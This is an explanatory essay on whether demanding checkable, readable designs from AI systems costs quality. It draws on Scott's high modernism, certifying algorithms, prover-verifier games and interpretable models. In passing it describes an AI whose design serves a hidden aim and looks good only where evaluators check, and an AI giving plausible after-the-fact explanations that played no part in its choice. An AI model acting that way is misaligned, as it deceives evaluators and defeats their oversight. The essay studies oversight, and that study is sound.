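# Does Requiring Checkable Designs from AI Lead to Simpler and Worse Ones?

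## What it means to check a design, and what insisting on it can cost

A design is checkable if someone who could not have produced it can still reliably judge whether it is good. This matters when an AI system gives people a plan, a machine or a set of rules for an institution that they could not have worked out themselves. The person or body that decides whether to adopt the design is the evaluator. One cautious policy for evaluators is to adopt only what they can check.

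Many critics of requiring checkable designs from AI draw on the political scientist James C. Scott, who in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) traced a series of failed state schemes partly to planners who simplified what they governed until they could see it from the centre. These critics fear that the requirement will favour tidy, uniform schemes and leave out local practical knowledge, the skill that people gain by working in one place and find hard to write down. Other writers think checkable designs give up little, and a third group thinks people cannot check the best designs at all. The groups disagree partly because "check" covers several quite different activities.

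### Why evaluators want a check

Engineers already face small versions of the decision. Google DeepMind (2025) used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves computer code, to find a scheduling rule for Google's data centres, and reports an average gain of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also found unnecessary bits to remove from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips. According to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, the chip's designers checked that the change was correct before it went into an upcoming chip. These designs were narrow, and specialists evaluated them. A town council would be much less able to check an AI-written plan for its water or taxes.

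An AI may produce a bad design by mistake. It may also aim at something other than what the evaluator wanted, because its training rewarded a measure that only roughly matched the goal. These dangers call for somewhat different checks. A mistake can turn up anywhere in a design, so checking a few places at random has a fair chance of exposing it. A design that serves another aim may look good in exactly the places the evaluator is likely to check.

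The hope behind requiring checkable designs is that judging a design is easier than inventing one. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike describes a language model that writes an entire code base. People would struggle to evaluate all of it, since it might contain many subtle bugs. But if another model points to a possible bug, a person can decide whether it is one far more easily than they could have found it. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, says that methods for overseeing tasks too complex for experts to evaluate work only if verification is easier than generation.

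### An invented example: water for 400 farms

In an invented case, a valley has one reservoir, a network of canals and 400 farms. An elected water board, whose members know farming but not optimisation, asks an AI system how to share out the water, and the AI returns two designs.

Design A is a rota with three rules. Every farm draws water on a fixed day of the cycle. The length of its turn depends on its acreage. When the reservoir runs low, all turns shrink by the same fraction.

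Design B has thousands of settings, which determine how long and how wide each gate opens for each field in each week of the season. The AI predicts that Design B will yield 12% more crop than Design A. The same AI proposed Design B, so the board would like to check this prediction too.

### Four ways of checking

The board can check a design by reading it. A design is readable if an evaluator can follow how it works by inspecting it. Design A is readable because a member can go through it in a few minutes and say what will happen to any farm in a dry July. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule was also readable, and Google DeepMind counts the human-readable code as an operational advantage because engineers can interpret it, debug it and predict what it will do. Design B is not readable, because although a member can look up and understand any single setting, nobody can hold thousands of them in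 mind and see why together they should produce a bigger harvest. Reading a design also may not show how well it works, since the board may understand every word of Design A and still not know whether it grows much food.

Testing does not examine how a design works. The board runs the design in a simulation or on a few farms and compares the results with a specification, an explicit statement of what the design must achieve. Design B is as easy to test as Design A. But a trial covers only the weather that occurred during it, and a trial on 40 farms may miss what happens in the canals when all 400 follow the plan.

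A test is also no better than its specification. In *Beyond transparency*, the philosopher Durán (2025) discusses a neural network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained in 2016 to sort some 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. They reported about 95% accuracy. When they retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the first result was more than an accident of fitting. Durán argues that these results don't justify believing that a person is a criminal because of their face. They showed only that the network could reproduce the labels, which is a different claim. The water board could make the same mistake if it judged Design B by this year's harvest while the design was running down the groundwater.

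A design can also come with a certificate, which is extra evidence that lets a weaker checker confirm a stated property. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) defines a certifying algorithm as one that takes an input *x* and returns an output *y* together with a witness *w*. A separate checker accepts the three only if *w* proves that *y* is a correct output for *x*. In *Certifying Algorithms*, the computer scientist Kurt Mehlhorn gives the example of a program that decides whether two colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, and the user has to trust it. If a certifying program answers yes, it also returns the colouring. If it answers no, it returns a closed loop with an odd number of points, which can't be coloured this way with two colours. The user can confirm either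 answer quickly without seeing the program, and Mehlhorn notes that its owner could keep it secret and publish only the checker.

One of the general techniques on Mehlhorn's list, linear programming duality, would suit the water board. Suppose the board accepts a table that gives the crop *c* each field produces per unit of water, and suppose, to keep things simple, that crop grows in proportion to water. A schedule is a list *x* of non-negative amounts, one per field. The canals and the reservoir impose limits, which one can write as *Ax* ≤ *b*. The AI claims that no permissible schedule produces more than Design B. As a certificate it supplies a price for each limit, with no price below zero, chosen so that one unit of water for any field uses up capacity worth at least the crop that the unit produces. In symbols, the prices *y* satisfy *yA* ≥ *c*. Then for every permissible schedule

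*cx* ≤ *yAx* ≤ *yb*,

so *yb* is a ceiling on the harvest. If Design B's harvest equals *yb*, nothing can beat it. Finding the schedule and the prices may take a powerful system, but confirming them takes only multiplication, addition and comparison, which a clerk with a spreadsheet could do.

The board has confirmed only that Design B is the best schedule given the table. If the table is wrong about the clay soil at the north end of the valley, the crop will fail even though the proof is valid. To catch such an error, the board would have to test the table or ask the people who farm the clay.

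Finally, the board can rely on a record of past success. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, list a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations as one of four sources of justified trust in computer simulations that nobody can fully survey, alongside verification and validation, robustness analysis and expert knowledge. If the same AI had designed schedules for thirty other valleys and harvests had risen in most of them, the board would have a reason to take its new schedule seriously. That reason is weaker when the new design is unlike the old ones, because the AI's record then includes no designs like it. Durán makes the related point that an algorithm's reliability is its tendency to give true outputs, which a track record alone does not establish.

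In practice an evaluator would combine these checks. A sensible board might confirm the certificate with a spreadsheet, try Design B on some of the clay fields, and call someone in another valley.

### Checkable, readable and legible

Reading is only one way of checking, so an unreadable design may still be checkable. Durán, a philosopher of computing, draws a similar distinction between justification by transparency, which means showing how an algorithm's inner workings led to its output, and justification by external signs that the algorithm is reliable. His example of the second is the microscope, which scientists trust because its makers used the laws of optics to build and calibrate it, and because a trained community can accept or reject what an observer claims to have seen.

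"Legible" causes more confusion, because two literatures use it to mean different things. In AI research, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) use it in *Prover-verifier games improve legibility of LLM outputs* to describe reasoning that is "clear and easy to check". They trained a strong language model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much weaker model could verify. Legibility here is a property of the AI's answer, and it means checkability, achieved mostly through readable text.

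Scott writes about the legibility of societies, by which he means arranging land, people or practices so that a central authority can see, count and administer them. His example in Cato Unbound's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010) is a road between Durham and Guilford in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, which tells each of them where it goes. Several nearby towns also have a Durham Road, and an ambulance dispatcher can't work with that, so the state calls this one Route 77. The old names were clear to residents and illegible only to an outsider who needed one scheme for every town. Scott draws the same contrast with beehives. The arrangement of cells in old straw hives varied from one hive to the next, whereas the modern hive has separate chambers and evenly spaced frames that let a keeper inspect the colony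 and take honey without destroying it.

A demand for readable designs can be met without making society more legible in Scott's sense, though the two senses are easy to confuse. In the water example, the board needs a list of farms and their acreages to run Design A. To run Design B, it needs to know the soil, crop and gate of every field, and to keep that register up to date. So Design B, which nobody on the board can read, would make the valley much more legible in Scott's sense than Design A would. Another design might set only how much water enters each canal and let the farmers along it divide the water among themselves. The board could read and test that design, and most of what happens on the farms would stay out of any central record.

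This does not answer the critics' worry, because an evaluator who finds it hard to judge a messy local arrangement may well prefer one that looks orderly from a distance. But that is a claim about how evaluators behave under pressure, and it needs separate evidence.

### Where the cost can arise

Suppose Design B really is 12% better, but the board ends up with Design A because of its policy. This could happen in two ways, which have different remedies.

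One loss occurs when nobody proposes Design B. The board may have told the AI to offer only designs with a handful of rules, or the AI may have learned from earlier refusals that complicated plans are a waste of effort. This loss comes from restricting the search, and it is hard to see because the board never hears of the design. To measure it, someone has to run the search both with and without the restriction.

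A team at Google DeepMind came close to doing this for a problem much like the valley's. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, had groups of four people play a game with a common pool of up to 200 units. In each round a planner shares out resources from the pool, and each player decides how much to keep and how much to return. What the players return grows by 40%. An AI planner, trained to maximise what players took home in total, produced a surplus about 150% greater than the best of three hand-designed rules. Its policy, Koster and colleagues write, "remains hard to understand or explain". So they studied its behaviour and built a simple rule to imitate it. If *R* is the size of the pool and *c*ᵢ is what player *i* returned in the last round, the player receives

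*w* · *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) · *R* · *c*ᵢ/Σ*c*, with *w* = (*R*/200)²².

The first term is an equal share, and the second is a share proportional to what the player gave back. The large exponent keeps the rule close to proportional until the pool is almost full, with *w* at about 0.1 for 180 units and 1 for 200.

In one experiment the simple rule matched the AI planner's surplus and spread it more equally. In a later one, against a planner retrained on more data, it earned slightly less, was again more equal, and players preferred it. The restriction therefore reduced the surplus slightly or not at all. Two features of the study limit how far this result carries over. The researchers found the simple rule by looking at what the unrestricted search had produced, so a board that forbade complicated proposals from the start might never have found it. A simple rule may also be close to the best possible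 in a game with four players and one pool, but not for 400 farms on different soils.

A related loss occurs in language models, which become less accurate when their training rewards checkable solutions and not only correct ones. Researchers call this the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose to avoid it by training one model only to find correct answers and a second to put those answers into checkable form without changing them. If that division also works for designs, an evaluator could leave the search for a design unrestricted and still require a check at the end.

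The board can also end up with Design A if the AI proposes Design B but the board rejects it because it cannot confirm that the design is good. This is a false rejection, and fixing it takes a better check, such as the certificate above, rather than a wider search. The policy exists to prevent the opposite error, adopting a bad design that looked good. If the board reduces false rejections simply by becoming more lenient, it will adopt more bad designs. Both errors depend heavily on the form of the proposal. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the work by Kirchner and colleagues, reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when assessing solutions from a model trained hard for correctness alone as when assessing less optimised solutions.

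Checking also takes time and money, even when it ends in the right decision. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it oneself, and that some proposals are far quicker to make than to verify. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for a population would take years. Farm designs are more like the diet, quick to propose and slow to test. Suppose the board tries Design B on 40 of the 400 farms for two seasons, the farms are alike, and the AI was right. The other 360 farms go without their extra 12% for two years, so the valley loses a little over a fifth of one year's harvest, on top of paying for the monitoring.

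The board can shift the loss from one of these places to another. If it relies on reading alone and pays for no trials or certificates, checking costs it almost nothing, but it will reject Design B and every design like it, and may eventually stop receiving them. If it spends heavily on checking, it rejects fewer good designs but adopts them later. That delay may be tolerable if the valley sells its crops to nobody. But if the next valley sells in the same market and adopted Design B in the first spring without a trial, the delay also puts the board's valley at a competitive disadvantage. The size of that disadvantage depends on how often such unchecked designs fail.

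## The view that checkable designs repeat the errors of high modernism

Scott uses "high modernism" to mean a strong confidence that planners can redesign society from above on scientific and geometrically orderly lines. He accepts some simplification, since a government needs simple records to levy a fair tax or trace an epidemic. In *Seeing Like a State*, he objects to officials who simplify their picture of a place and then rebuild the place to match the picture. He begins with forests, where he can trace both steps.

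### German scientific forestry

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much revenue the state's forests could yield each year. Villagers used the forests for grazing, firewood, game and medicinal plants, but those uses brought the treasury little revenue, so the officials counted only timber. The forester Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through sample plots with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They put a nail in every tree, then counted the missing nails of each colour to find the number of trees of each size. Mathematicians worked out how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size contained, so a forester could use a table to estimate the timber in a whole forest.

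Foresters then changed the forests themselves to fit the simplified description. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. They usually chose Norway spruce, which grew fast and sold well. The trees in such a forest were easy to count, and crews with little experience could look after them by following a few general rules.

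The first planting did well, and gave more usable and more uniform timber than the old forest had. Scott attributes this to the soil that the old mixed forest had built up. The spruces depleted that soil and put little back, and nobody noticed because the tables had never included soil.

The second planting grew less well because the cycle that returned nutrients to the soil had nearly stopped. Scott quotes the German forester Richard Plochmann, who put the loss of production at 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce. The rows also suffered more from storms and from spruce-specific insects and diseases, which now had an unbroken supply of trees. Foresters tried to restore some of what they had cleared away by putting up nest boxes for birds and bringing in ant colonies.

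A spruce crop could take about eighty years to mature, and by Scott's account about a century passed before the damage was plain. A forester could have measured the trees every year of a long career and found them excellent each time. This is a problem for anyone who expects a trial to catch a bad design. But the villagers lost their grazing and game almost at once, and could have reported this if asked.

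The method spread even though it had failed. The psychiatrist and essayist Alexander (2017) writes in *Book Review* that "everyone involved got promoted". *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), an essay on Scott's book, points to the ecological damage that followed when foresters took the same principles to Southeast Asia.

### Resettled villages and a mango tree

Scott finds the same pattern where planners rearranged people. Between 1973 and 1976 the Tanzanian government moved at least five million people into planned villages. It hoped to give them schools, clinics and clean water, which cost less to provide when people live close together. Planners liked to set the houses in rows along a road, where officials could reach them. Farmers who knew the soils around their old homes had to farm where the planners put them. In Alexander's retelling of such schemes in East Africa, the crops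 died, the villagers drifted away, and governments kept trying to bring them back.

Scott calls the knowledge that these plans left out metis, a Greek word for practical skill and cunning. One of his examples comes from a Malaysian village, where large red ants were spoiling the fruit on a mango tree at the house where he lived. Mat Isa, the elderly head of the household, knew that small black ants were enemies of the red ones and left mangoes on the tree alone. He also knew that black ants laid eggs in the fallen leaves of the nipah palm, which curl into tubes as they dry. He set out nipah leaves for several weeks, until they were full of eggs, then propped them against the trunk. The black ants drove out the red ones, which saved the fruit.

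Anyone can write this method down, as Scott did. But it works only near nipah palms and black ants. Mat Isa knew it because he had watched one compound for years and cared about the fruit. A ministry writing one pest-control rule for every orchard in the country would have had no reason to ask him.

Writers disagree about how much such cases show. *High modernism and expert knowledge* reads Scott as an opponent of authoritarian planning, not of science, and Scott himself treats the wish for legibility as only one of four conditions that together produce disaster. Alexander thinks the book "amply proves" that peasants know a great deal about their own land, but notes that most of its good examples come from farming and resettlement. He also lists Scott's concessions, including the benefits of standard units of measurement and the apparent success of modern timber farms. His counterexample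 is the Meiji Restoration, when Japan's rulers changed almost everything at once and succeeded. Scott chose his cases because they had failed, so they can show how a tidy plan goes wrong and why the people who approved it may be slow to find out, but not how often tidy plans fail.

### From planners to AI systems

Nobody in Scott's book asks a machine for a plan, so critics who apply it to AI have to add something. Their argument has four steps:

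1. An evaluator approves the designs it can follow.
2. Uniform designs with few parts are easier to follow.
3. Approval therefore favours such designs, even over better ones.
4. An AI trained on approval learns to propose them.

Scott gives the most support to the claim that uniformity makes things easier to follow. His foresters could count a spruce plantation from a table, but not an old forest. But his evidence is about legible places, and the argument about AI needs a claim about readable plans. The two often go together, since a plan to plant spruce everywhere takes one sentence and produces a forest that is easy to count, but the water board's Design B has one without the other.

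Scott only partly supports the idea that evaluators approve what they can follow. The officials he describes liked rows of spruce because they could tax and manage them, and would have liked them just as much if they had understood the old forest perfectly. A water board that turns down a complicated schedule, by contrast, does so because it can't tell whether the schedule is any good. The result might be the same, but showing that would take evidence about how reviewers treat unfamiliar proposals, which Scott doesn't provide.

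His histories do support the claim that approval can favour tidy schemes over better ones, because governments kept adopting tidy schemes after they had failed. He argues that they did so partly because the schemes helped the state tax and control people, even when they produced less food or timber. An evaluator with no interest in taxing or controlling people would have less reason to keep approving designs that fail.

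The claim about what an AI learns is entirely an extension of Scott's argument. It rests on the way developers train many AI systems, which is to have people rate the systems' outputs and then adjust the systems to produce more of what people rated highly. A hypothetical example shows how quickly this could narrow the range of proposals, even if no evaluator asks for simple plans. Suppose an AI proposes 50 plain plans and 50 intricate ones that are equally good on average. Evaluators can follow more of the plain plans, so they approve 60% of those and only 20% of the intricate ones, or 30 plain plans and 10 intricate ones. If developers retrain the AI to propose plans in the same proportions as the approved ones, 75% of the next batch will be plain. At the same approval rates, the share rises to 90% after a second round and about 96% after a third.

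This loss occurs when nobody proposes the better design. Based on the calculation, evaluators might not notice it, and might even conclude that their policy does little harm, because almost everything they now receive is easy to approve. But the calculated result depends on evaluators judging plans by reading them. If they approved plans according to the harvest in a trial, intricate plans would pass as often as plain ones of equal quality, and the proportions would not change.

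To reach Scott's conclusion, the argument must also assume that a plain plan has to leave out local practical knowledge, but some plain plans don't. The rule that lets the farmers along each canal divide its water is very short, and it leaves them free to use everything they know. The critics would have to show that evaluators are less willing to approve such plans, perhaps because they don't specify in advance how much water each farm will get.

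### Experts who must explain themselves

Scott's planners lacked the knowledge that their schemes left out. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen makes a related argument in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022) about experts who have the knowledge but stop using it because they have to explain themselves to people who lack it. He argues that outsiders ask experts to justify what they do, but many of the experts' real reasons are inaccessible to outsiders. This pressures experts to offer reasons that outsiders can grasp, which distorts both what they say and what they do.

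The argument depends mostly on the claim that outsiders can't grasp experts' real reasons. Nguyen gives two grounds for this claim. Some reasoning is fully explicit but takes training to assess, as when a climate scientist compares two computer models. Other reasons are hard for even the expert to put into words. For example, a skilled paediatrician can see at a glance that a baby needs urgent care, from an impression of skin tone, movement and eye contact. Nguyen draws on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that beginners use clear and simple rules and depart from them as they gain experience. On this view, demanding explicit reasons would force experts, in Nguyen's phrase, "to reason like beginners".

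The distortion comes in degrees. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whose 2002 lectures on trust Nguyen builds on, feared that experts would invent reasons to give the public and otherwise carry on as before. A doctor might act on instinct and then write down something that fits the official criteria. Nguyen calls this Deception and considers it the mildest effect. In what he calls Limitation, experts do only what they can justify to the public. In Guidance, they start to choose their actions by how well they can justify them.

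The United States' National Endowment for the Arts, a public funder of artists, illustrates the difference. Members of Congress accused it of mishandling money because plays it had funded sold few tickets. The Endowment could have replied that the plays were daring or original, but judging that takes expertise, and Congress couldn't distinguish a sincere answer from a cover for favouritism. Nguyen imagines that the Endowment might respond by ruling out plays with no hope of decent sales and choosing among the rest on merit, which would be Limitation. Or it might start looking for plays that would sell, which would be Guidance.

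Nguyen cites the historian Theodore Porter's account of the US Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps built public works for over a century without formal cost-benefit analysis, weighing several kinds of value in words. Members of Congress kept accusing it of favouring some states over others, so it adopted cost-benefit analysis, which produced figures that outsiders could audit. According to Nguyen, the engineers then came to rely mainly on these analyses to choose projects, and they tended to leave out values they could not express in money.

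The three effects also apply to an AI that proposes designs. It could find a design by a method that nobody can follow and attach a plausible explanation that played no part in the search. It could search only among designs for which it has an honest explanation that evaluators will accept. Or it could treat ease of explanation as part of what makes a design good. Training on approval would produce the third effect in the calculation above. Nguyen's experts drift into it over years, through bonuses, rankings and the comfort of having a clear target, and some of them resist. A trained model would develop it differently, so his cases are evidence of how the demand affects people but only an analogy for how it affects machines.

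Nguyen argues that evaluators don't escape the problem by judging results and ignoring reasons. This leaves experts more freedom, he agrees, but outsiders can still choose the wrong measure of success. He cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry on the US State Department's reports on human trafficking, which rate countries partly by how many sex traffickers they arrest and convict. A government that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would convict fewer traffickers, so it would look like a failure in the reports. The water board would face the same difficulty in deciding what a trial should measure.

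Nguyen thinks transparency is often necessary because experts can be corrupt, biased or careless. He considers surveillance most justified when the people being watched are likely to be corrupt and those watching them are careful and well-intentioned. Someone who fears that an AI may be pursuing an aim of its own will say that this describes the AI case rather well. Nguyen also sees more room for outside judgement where outsiders understand the goal better than the experts do, as patients often do with their own health. Farmers are in that position when deciding what they want from the water. His case studies, which he says he picked as the starkest illustrations, show experts under strong pressure from crude measures, but they don't show how much worse the experts' decisions became.

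Some AI safety researchers make a similar point with the game of Go. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players, searched through possible continuations, which a person can follow as a series of board positions. It also used a neural network, trained on a huge number of games, to score how promising each position looked. Nobody can trace that score back through the games that produced it. If AlphaGo's designers had moved most of its computing time from the network to the search, to make its reasons easier to follow, it would have played worse. A human master who played only the moves he could best justify would also play worse, because much of his skill is a feeling for positions that he can't fully explain.

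The example also shows how an explanation can mislead without containing anything false. AlphaGo could output, as the reasons for its move, a few continuations that happened to agree with the network's score. A beginner might find them convincing and still not know why the move was good. A weak explanation can also lead someone to give up a sound conclusion. When asked for reasons, he may offer an argument that he thought of afterwards, and if someone refutes it, he may abandon the conclusion even though it never depended on that argument.

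This thought experiment is easier to accept for Go than for most designs. Go players don't need to justify their moves, because every game ends with a winner, and a few hundred games show how good a master is even if nobody can follow the master's reasoning. A national pension system runs once and takes decades to produce a result, so an evaluator who stops relying on reasons has much less evidence to use instead. The judge's track record can partly make up for this. Someone who can't explain a hunch can still say that it comes from a hundred similar cases, and how often such hunches have turned out right.

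### A theorem about treating unlike cases alike

Scott's foresters treated different patches of soil alike, and the planners in Tanzania did the same with different farms. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2019), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan use a formal model to study the harm from this kind of simplification. In their model, an institution such as a college or a lender ranks applicants and accepts those at the top. They prove that for any simple ranking rule, there is a more complex one that picks better applicants and also accepts more people from a disadvantaged group.

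Each applicant in the model has a list of features *x*, such as grades and test scores, and belongs to an advantaged group *A* or a disadvantaged group *D*. A function *f*(*x*) gives the applicant's true quality. It depends only on the features, so two applicants with the same features are equally good whichever group they belong to. The disadvantage lies in how common the features are. If μ(*x*, *A*) is the share of the population that has features *x* and belongs to *A*, then whenever *f*(*x*) > *f*(*x*′),

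μ(*x*, *A*)/μ(*x*, *D*) > μ(*x*′, *A*)/μ(*x*′, *D*).

The better the features, the higher the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged people among those who have them. Every combination of features occurs in both groups, and no two averages of *f* are equal by coincidence.

A simple rule sorts applicants into cells. Each cell fixes the values of some features and ignores the others, for example "has a degree, whatever the test score". Everyone in a cell gets the same score, the average quality of the people in it, and at least one cell must contain people of different quality. Many standard kinds of readable model have this form, including short decision trees and scores that use only a few variables. The efficiency of a rule is the average quality of the people it accepts, and its equity is the fraction of them who come from group *D*.

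This example is adapted from Kleinberg and Mullainathan. Suppose half of the valley's 400 farms lie on the valley floor and half in the hills, and the board has a limited number of grants for sprinklers. Sprinklers do almost nothing for the harvest unless the soil is both deep and well drained. On the valley floor, 144 farms have both qualities, 36 have only deep soil, 16 have only good drainage and 4 have neither. In the hills the figures are 4, 16, 36 and 144, in the same order. Each of the 4 hill farms with both qualities gains exactly as much from sprinklers as each of the 144 such farms on the floor.

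The board wants a rule that everyone can follow, so it looks only at the depth of the soil. Of the 200 farms with deep soil, 148 are suitable for sprinklers. The board draws the winners from these 200 at random. It could instead make one exception and give grants to the four hill farms that have both qualities before drawing from the other 196. Or it could rank every farm by its true gain, putting hill farms first when gains are equal. The table gives the average result for 20 grants and for 148.

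| Rule | Suitable farms, 20 grants | Hill farms, 20 grants | Suitable farms, 148 grants | Hill farms, 148 grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil depth only | 14.8 | 2.0 | 109.5 | 14.8 |
| Soil depth, with one exception | 15.8 | 5.3 | 109.8 | 15.8 |
| Exact ranking | 20.0 | 4.0 | 148.0 | 4.0 |

The rule with the exception beats the simple rule in every column. By lumping farms together, the board wasted grants on badly drained land and passed over hill farms that would have used them well. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's first theorem is that such an improvement always exists. For every simple rule, there is another that is at least as efficient and at least as equitable however many applicants the institution accepts, and strictly better on both counts for some number of acceptances. The most accurate rule is not always such an improvement. With 148 grants, the exact ranking serves only four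 hill farms, fewer than the simple rule does.

Their second theorem shows how simplifying a rule creates a temptation to favour one group. When a rule ignores group membership and lumps together applicants of different quality, adding group membership makes it more efficient and less equitable. If the board knows both the depth and the drainage of a farm's soil, knowing the farm's location doesn't help it predict the likely gain. If it knows only the depth, location does help, because 80% of the deep-soil farms on the valley floor are suitable and only 20% of those in the hills are. A board that wanted the largest harvest would then favour the valley floor. With 20 grants it would reach 16 suitable farms instead of 14.8, but no hill farms.

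Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest that something like this may explain the results of a field experiment by Agan and Starr on hiring in the United States. Some places had banned employers from asking applicants about criminal records, partly to help people who had them. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the bans, possibly because employers who could no longer ask about records used race as a rough substitute.

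The theorems support the critics' worry about uniform treatment, though less than the title suggests. They prove that a better rule exists but don't guarantee any minimum improvement. In the table, the exception adds one suitable farm when there are 20 grants, and a third of a farm when there are 148. The model assumes that true quality is known. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that people often choose simple models because complex ones fit chance patterns in past data and predict new cases less well, but the theorems leave out this advantage. The model also assigns no value to being able to find mistakes in a rule, which is why an evaluator wants a readable one.

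Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorems cover rules for ranking cases and define simplicity as ignoring some of the features. They therefore apply to a canal network or a constitution only where it contains rules that sort people or places into classes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also warn that other definitions may lead to different results and that simplification is only one way to make a model interpretable. Even within their model, the better rule may be readable. Any member of the board could follow "Hill farms with deep, well-drained soil first, then everyone else with deep soil", but this rule doesn't count as simple under the definition because its second group takes in all the deep-soil farms except four.

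## The view that checkable designs lose little and are safer to run

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that in nearly every field of research and development, verifying work is much easier than producing it. This is a reason to expect that an evaluator who insists on checking designs will turn away few good ones, contrary to what the critics who draw on Scott assume. Christiano supports his claim with examples rather than a theory, and says he has first-hand experience of only a few of the fields.

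### Checking with help

One of his examples is the scientific paper. He says a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it. In machine learning, the paper often doesn't contain enough to judge the work, so a reader may also need the code or an independent replication. Software is easier to judge than to write if the evaluator can run it, get a clear account of what the programmer did and why, and ask for good tests. Physicists can confirm that quantum mechanics explains what they observe far more easily than they could have invented it.

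Christiano thinks the same holds for a graphics chip or a quantum computer, and that this is completely clear when the evaluator can run experiments on the finished machine. He is a little less sure about judging a chip's design and manufacturing process, where he has less direct experience. That difference matters for institutions, because people usually have to choose an institution before they can test it.

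In most of these examples the evaluator has help, such as experiments, explanations or tests. The water board could ask its AI for explanations and tests, but an AI with an aim of its own might supply misleading ones. Christiano answers that someone who tries hard to build hardware that people will think is useful typically ends up building useful hardware. He says that building a convincing fake is possible but apparently much harder. And if someone else argues that the hardware is a fake, judging that argument is easier than building the fake.

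If Christiano is right, adopting only designs that people can check need not reduce the choice of designs much. The reduction depends on how much easier it is to check a design than to make it. Suppose the board can pay for one year of expert work. If checking takes a tenth of the work of making a design, the board can check designs that would have taken experts up to ten years to produce. If checking takes half the work, the limit is two years. An AI might offer a design that would have taken people a thousand years, and checking that would take a hundred years even at a tenth of the work.

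So checking has to be easier than designing, and the board also has to be able to do it. The best guess in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* is that Christiano believes something close to this, that verifying solutions is generally "easy" in some sense. Critics reply that non-experts often don't know what to look for.

### Many good models, some of them simple

Even if most good designs were hard to check, requiring checkable ones would lose little as long as one of the best was easy to check. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, gives a reason to expect this for models that predict outcomes from data. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She usually calls a model interpretable if its form is restricted so that people can understand it, as with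 a short list of rules.

Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used in bail and parole decisions. It is based on more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS used records from Broward County, Florida, to produce a model with only three rules. That model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. The two models had similar rates of false alarms and missed cases.

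CORELS finds such lists by minimising

(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, but Rudin and her collaborators proved theorems that let the program skip most of them, and it found the best list for Broward County in under a minute. An evaluator would want an AI's design to be like this list, which was easy to read even though it was hard to find.

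COMPAS is a weak benchmark, though. Rudin notes that experts designed it without standard machine learning, and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. Matching this secret score with three rules is therefore weaker evidence than matching the best unreadable model anyone could train. But Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones predicted reoffending about equally well.

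Her explanation for such ties starts from what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, which is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Let *L*(*f*) be the share of cases that a model *f* gets wrong, and let *f*\* be the best model in some class *F*. The Rashomon set contains every model that comes within a small margin θ of the best:

{*f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + θ}.

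If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can read. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses curves to explain why. A large enough set includes a complicated curve and every curve close to it, some of which are smoother and have simpler formulas.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) recommends running several standard machine learning methods before searching for a simple, readable model. If the methods score about the same, the search is more likely to succeed. In the paper's experiments, most methods scored about the same whenever there was a large set of models with nearly the best accuracy, and accurate simple models existed in those cases too.

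### What noise has to do with it

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that these ties come largely from noise, meaning randomness in the outcomes a model has to predict. For example, two people with identical records may leave prison on the same day, and only one finds a job. Noise makes a model's errors more variable, so a model that fits its training data well tends to do worse on new cases. Analysts notice this when they test on held-back data, and they switch to a simpler class of models, such as decision trees with fewer levels. A larger fraction of the models in the simpler class comes close to the best. Semenova and colleagues observed this increase in 19 data sets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

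Noise can also directly narrow the gap between models. Suppose a complicated model gets 10% of cases wrong and a simple one 15%, and chance then reverses a fifth of the outcomes. A model with error rate *e* now has error rate 0.8*e* + 0.2(1 − *e*), which is 26% for the complicated model and 29% for the simple one, so the gap shrinks from five points to three. If the reversals are real events, the complicated model has lost part of its advantage. If they are clerical errors, it is still five points more accurate on the true outcomes, although the measured gap is only three.

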